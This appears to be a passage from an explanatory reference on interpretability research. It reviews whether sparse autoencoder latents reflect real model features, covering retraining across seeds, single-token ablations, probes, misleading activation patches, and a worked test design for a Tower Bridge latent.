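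A dictionary entry for one fixed country-relation pair couldn't be recombined in this way. Similarly, the swap from Texas to California changed the state, but the model still named a capital. However, most of the country groups appeared from the first layer, where the model has had little chance to use context. They may therefore begin as detectors for a country's name, even if later layers use them for more than that.

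The model may also store a familiar entity as a unit. Nothing much follows from being a red triangle beyond being red and being a triangle. Einstein's year of birth, by contrast, doesn't follow from his being a German scientist. A model that can recall the year needs some way to distinguish him from other German scientists, and one way is to add a direction e for Einstein himself:

h = scientist + German + e

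If the three directions are at right angles and have length one, the penalty is 3 for three separate latents and √3, or about 1.73, for a single one. Without e, the penalty is 2 for two latents and about 1.41 for a single one. The penalty is lower for a single latent in both cases. If Einstein were the only German scientist in the training texts, the single latent would also be active in exactly the same places in both cases. So neither its existence nor the examples on which it is active would show whether the model stores Einstein as a unit.

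The two latents would differ in direction, since only one contains e. Researchers could in principle subtract the shared parts and test whether the model uses what is left to answer questions about Einstein but not about other German scientists. But they don't have a complete list of the parts, so what is left could just be a property they failed to subtract.

Evidence that networks form such units is limited. Uselis and colleagues found that CLIP seems to memorise combinations of colour and shape, which suggests that some networks do form them, even when representing colour and shape separately would be enough. Bolik and colleagues consider it unsettled how far combined latents reflect the model and how far they come from the autoencoder. One dictionary could contain both kinds of latent. "Einstein" might correspond to something the model stores, while "red triangle" might exist only because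 it lowers the autoencoder's loss.

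## Which tests show that a feature is stable and used?

Researchers test whether a latent, such as the one for Einstein, reflects something in the model by changing the wording of the text, retraining the autoencoder, switching to another kind of autoencoder, or intervening on the model. They then check what happens to the latent or its effect.

### Changing the words

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested the kind of latents that earlier studies had interpreted as signs of reasoning. Researchers usually find these latents by comparing worked solutions with ordinary text and picking the ones whose activity differs most. But worked solutions also contain more words such as "wait", "but" and "let", so this method would also pick a latent that only detects "wait".

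The researchers used six open models and 22 combinations of model, layer and source of reasoning text. From each combination they took the 100 latents with the largest difference. They then

1. found the words and short phrases on which each latent was most active;
2. inserted a few of them into web text that contained no reasoning;
3. measured how much the latent's activity rose, in standard deviations.

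Depending on the combination, 45 to 90 per cent of the latents rose by at least 0.2. This is a low threshold, and each latent was scored on the insertion method that worked best for it. In the Gemma 3 and DeepSeek models, 23 to 66 per cent met a stricter threshold of 0.8.

The remaining latents didn't respond to inserted words, so Ma and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, guess what each one detects and look for counterexamples. A counterexample was either text without reasoning that raised the latent's activation above half of its maximum on the reasoning samples, or a paraphrase that kept the reasoning but lowered the activation below a twentieth of that maximum. After up to ten rounds, Gemini classified none of the 248 latents as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

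A rate of zero partly reflects how strict the test is. A latent that tracks reasoning in most ordinary text can fail because of a few counterexamples found through a model's repeated attempts, and the same model also judged whether the latent passed. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning may also be spread over many latents. Still, the results are strong evidence that a large difference in a latent's activation between two sets of texts doesn't show what the latent represents.

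Ma and colleagues also explain why a sparse dictionary might favour cues. Suppose that the activation for a reasoning passage is

h = a·v + b·g

Here v is the direction of a cue that is the same in every passage, and g is spread over many other directions and varies with the wording. Let a and b be 1, let g have a typical length of 1 spread over 100 directions, and let the L1 penalty have a weight of 0.4, which lowers every latent's value by 0.2, with a minimum of zero. The cue's latent keeps a value of 0.8, which preserves 64 per cent of the cue's squared length. Each entry of g is typically about 0.1, below the cut-off of 0.2, so only about 1 per cent of g's squared length survives on average. This model is idealised, but it suggests that the penalty favours names over descriptions, because a bridge's name is the same each time, while people can describe the bridge in many ways.

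### Training the autoencoder again

An autoencoder starts from random values, so a different random seed can produce a different dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) paired each latent in one dictionary with a latent in another to maximize total cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

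Two sparse autoencoders trained with different random seeds shared 42 per cent of their roughly 33,000 latents on Pythia-160M, and 30 per cent of roughly 131,000 on Llama 3 8B. Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of an autoencoder's latents appeared in no other run. Autoencoders with ReLU and an L1 penalty agreed across seeds more than TopK autoencoders did.

A latent that appears in only one of two runs can still have a convincing label. One such latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 out of 1 at predicting when it was active. The latent paired with it in the other run responded to characters inside longer words.

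The amount of training matters too. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on 100 to 150 million tokens and found that those trained from two different seeds shared 54 per cent of their latents for GPT-2 but only 11 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared a dictionary trained on 500 million tokens with others trained on less data. The table gives their results for Gemma-2-2B.

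| Training tokens | BatchTopK: same partner both times (%) | BatchTopK: shared (%) | ReLU: shared (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67 | 2 | 28 |
| 25 million | 80 | 17 | 41 |
| 50 million | 83 | 29 | 47 |

By 25 million tokens, the dictionaries preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the full dictionary did, although most of their latents did not closely match those in the full dictionary. Having the same partner twice is weak evidence by itself that two latents represent the same feature. In one such pair, with a similarity of about 0.5, one latent's label concerned medicine and the other's concerned mathematical notation. These figures may also overstate the agreement between independent runs, because two of the three pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print have the same index number in both dictionaries. That would be very unlikely unless the runs had started from the same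 random values.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that latents recur much more often in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 and checked how many of the other 95 dictionaries had a latent similar to a given one. On average, about 75 per cent of them did, though most latents recurred either nearly always or hardly ever. GPT-2 is a small model, the dictionaries had only about 16,000 latents, and a match required only similar decoder directions.

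The latents that rarely recurred were mostly detectors for surface patterns. Their labels mentioned substrings in 39 per cent of cases, compared with 11 per cent for the stable latents. Removing them also damaged the reconstruction less than removing a quarter as many stable latents did.

However, the unstable latents as a group occupied much the same part of activation space in every run. Suppose one dictionary has three latents at right angles, and another has a latent that points equally between them. Its cosine similarity with each of the three is 1/√3, or about 0.58, so it counts as unmatched even though it lies in the space they span. A latent that doesn't recur may therefore reflect real structure that another run divided differently.

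Finding a feature in every training run also doesn't show whether it represents an entity or only the entity's name. A detector for a bridge's name, or for a fixed combination of the bridge's properties, could well appear in every run, because each run uses the same text and loss that favoured it.

### Changing the kind of dictionary

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compares different kinds of autoencoders using the simplest latents, those that respond to one word and its variants. Removing one of these latents has a clear expected effect, which is to make the word less probable. Cho, Wu and colleagues removed a latent's contribution and measured the change in the model's score for the word. As a control, they removed other latents of similar strength.

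Removing the single-word latents lowered the word's score significantly more than the control did in 178 of 208 layers, counting layers separately for each combination of model and dictionary. Cho and colleagues selected latents whose directions resemble the word's input vector, and removing any such direction might lower the score. But when they compared the latents with controls that resembled a word's vector equally closely, the effect remained in eight of nine cases.

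They also read the activation at the same layer as if it were the model's final activation and ranked all words by their scores. The right-hand column gives the share of latents whose removal left the word's rank at no more than twice its original value, which indicates that the rest of the activation still favoured the word.

| Model | Dictionary | Layers with a significant effect | Rank roughly kept (%) |
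|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | 71 |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 68 |
| Gemma-3-1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | 91 |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | 98 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | 96 |

Cho and colleagues emphasise how redundant the LlamaScope latents are. But the LlamaScope results all come from Llama-based models, so the difference could come from the models rather than the dictionaries. The two Gemma models allow a fairer comparison because each was tested with two dictionaries. In Gemma-2-2B, both dictionaries give similar results. In Gemma-3-1B, the same kind of latent looks necessary in most layers with one dictionary and in about a third with the other.

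In 627 pairs of latents for the same word, the BatchTopK latents had larger effects than the GemmaScope ones, which use JumpReLU. The activation function doesn't explain this difference, because when only the activation function varied, JumpReLU latents had larger effects than TopK ones. Some other part of the training must matter, such as the text or the size of the dictionary.

Removing a proper noun's latent changed the word's score by more than 0.1 in only 13 per cent of cases, compared with 58 per cent for numbers. A proper noun's latent can therefore be accurate and still make little difference when removed.

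### Readable but not causal

A probe can read information that the model doesn't use for a given question, as with Qwen3-32B's record of the preceding character. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) looked for this gap during training, in eight saved versions of each of six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. In four kinds of simple answering task, linear probes had an AUROC of at least 0.99 by step 1,000 of 143,000. The largest model's own answer scores were barely better than chance at that point and reached 0.91 only at the end of training.

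Xun then added the probe's direction to the activation and measured how much the correct answer's score rose relative to its closest competitor's. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step, the effect was within two standard deviations of the effect of random directions. Chance alone would put about two of the 48 outside that range. In four of the five that were outside it, adding the probe's direction pushed the model away from the correct answer.

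The representations in Xun's experiments hardly become causal, although Xun concludes that they become readable before they become causal. The largest effect was 0.016, which is below the measurement noise Xun gives for the two largest models (0.029 and 0.033), so the test could easily miss a small effect in those models.

The model might also use the same information along a different direction, because the best direction for a probe isn't always the one that later layers use. Near-perfect accuracy so early in training suggests that something in the prompts may reveal the answer, which a control task could check. The study is a preprint by one researcher, and its replication on two OLMo-2 models counts as "weak" under the rules Xun set in advance.

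### How interventions can mislead

The opposite mistake is also possible, since a patch can change the answer through a direction that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how. Suppose an activation has two entries, (x, y), and only y affects the output. It is (1, 0) in a prompt about Tower Bridge and (−1, 0) in a prompt about Brooklyn Bridge. So x differs between the bridges but has no effect, while y could change the answer but is always 0. A researcher now patches the Brooklyn prompt along the direction v = (1, 1)/√2:

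1. The inner product with v is 1/√2 for Tower Bridge and −1/√2 for Brooklyn Bridge, a difference of √2.
2. The patch therefore adds √2 × v = (1, 1) to the Brooklyn activation.
3. The activation becomes (0, 1), and the output changes because y is now 1.

The patch used the difference in x to switch on y, a direction that Makelov and colleagues call dormant. Copying the whole activation reveals the problem, because it gives (1, 0) and leaves the output unchanged.

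This can happen in real models because their feed-forward layers have more hidden units than the residual stream has entries, so many directions among the hidden units have no effect on the layer's output. An automatic search for the direction with the largest patching effect can find a mixture like v. Makelov and colleagues found such mixtures in a task about names, in a layer that earlier work had judged to contribute almost nothing. They also found them when models recalled facts.

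The same algebra also allows the interpretation that (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 both carry the bridge's identity and both affect the output, but their effects cancel. Makelov and colleagues find this implausible in general, because nearly every feed-forward layer between two communicating parts of a model would then have to contain such a pair. They don't reject patching along directions. In the same task, they found one direction that also passed further checks of how the model used it, and they consider patches to the residual stream less prone to the problem.

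Steering has a different limitation because it can show that a direction changes a model's output without showing what the direction represents. Peng and colleagues recount that Anthropic found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge and, by changing it, produced a chatbot that always mentioned the bridge. A direction that only made the bridge's name more probable might have the same effect. Similarly, Ma and colleagues point out that strengthening a latent for "wait" can make a model write "wait" more often, and so change its style, even if the latent doesn't represent reflection.

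A large effect can also come from damaging the model. When Ma and colleagues steered Gemma-3-12B with one of their candidate latents, at twice its highest natural value, accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 37.9 to 13.6 per cent, but any large disturbance might cause such a drop.

### Testing a latent for one bridge

Suppose that an autoencoder on the residual stream of an open model has a latent whose most active texts all mention Tower Bridge in London. The latent might detect the name, code the combination "lifting bridge in London", or represent that particular bridge. Conveniently, there is another Tower Bridge in Sacramento, California. A researcher could proceed as follows:

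1. Check that the model knows which river the London bridge crosses, when it opened and that it lifts, and that it can tell the bridge from the one in Sacramento.
2. Decide in advance what counts as active, such as half of the latent's highest value on ordinary mentions, and what counts as inactive, such as a twentieth.
3. Write many versions of each test text. Include descriptions of other Thames bridges in similar words, because even static embeddings link words like "Thames" and "ships" to the bridge.
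4. Train autoencoders with several seeds and of at least two kinds, and look for latents that match in both direction and activity.
5. On questions about the bridge, replace the latent's contribution with that of a similar latent for Brooklyn Bridge. Compare the effect with copying the whole activation and with adding a random vector of the same length.

The table is this reference's own illustration and doesn't report an experiment.

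| Test | If it detects the name | If it codes "lifting bridge in London" | If it represents the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description without the name: "the Thames crossing that opens for ships" | Inactive | Active | Active |
| Another thing with the same name: Tower Bridge in Sacramento | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| A changed property: engineers weld the roadway shut, and the story goes on to call the bridge "it" | Inactive at "it" | Inactive at "it" | Active at "it" |
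| Two bridges with swapped properties: in a story, London Bridge lifts and Tower Bridge doesn't | Active at "Tower Bridge" | Active at "London Bridge", or at both names | Active at "Tower Bridge" |
| A retrained dictionary | A match is likely | A match, or separate latents for "lifting" and "London" | A match, or several latents that cover the same space |
| Patching on a question about the bridge | The answer may change if the question uses the name, but not if it uses a description | Answers about lifting or location change, but not the year of opening | Answers about all these facts change, however the question refers to the bridge |

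The result in every row could still be inconclusive. The description could activate either a latent for the entity or a latent for the combination of London and a lifting bridge, so it can't distinguish the two. A text about one of the smaller lifting bridges in London's docks would help, because it should activate only the latent for the combination. If the latent being tested is inactive on the description, a more specific latent may have absorbed that case, so the researcher should also train a probe on the activations.

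The test with Sacramento works only if the text mentions the city before the bridge's name, because the model can't use words that come after the name when it processes it. A latent that is active on the name may still represent the London bridge if the model has confused the two bridges, so the researcher should ask the model which river the bridge in the text crosses.

The story about the welded roadway gives limited evidence, because models seem to leave earlier records in place and apply changes only when a question requires it. A latent for the combination could therefore stay active after the change. In the test with swapped properties, the model may ignore the story because it contradicts what the model learned in training. In both tests, the researcher should check that the model answers questions according to the story before drawing a conclusion from the latent.

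Retraining is the least informative test for choosing among the three explanations, because a match could appear under any of them. It mainly shows whether the latent depends on one particular run. A patch with no effect may mean that the model has the same information elsewhere. If patching only along the latent's direction has an effect but copying the whole activation does not, that suggests a dormant pathway.

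Suppose the latent is active on the description and inactive for Sacramento, and patching it changes the opening year the model gives in answer to a question that never uses the name. This would not be explained if the latent represented only the name or only "lifting bridge in London". It could still be explained if the latent represented a larger combination of properties that includes the year. Each further fact that changes with the patch makes that explanation less likely, but no list of questions can rule it out completely.
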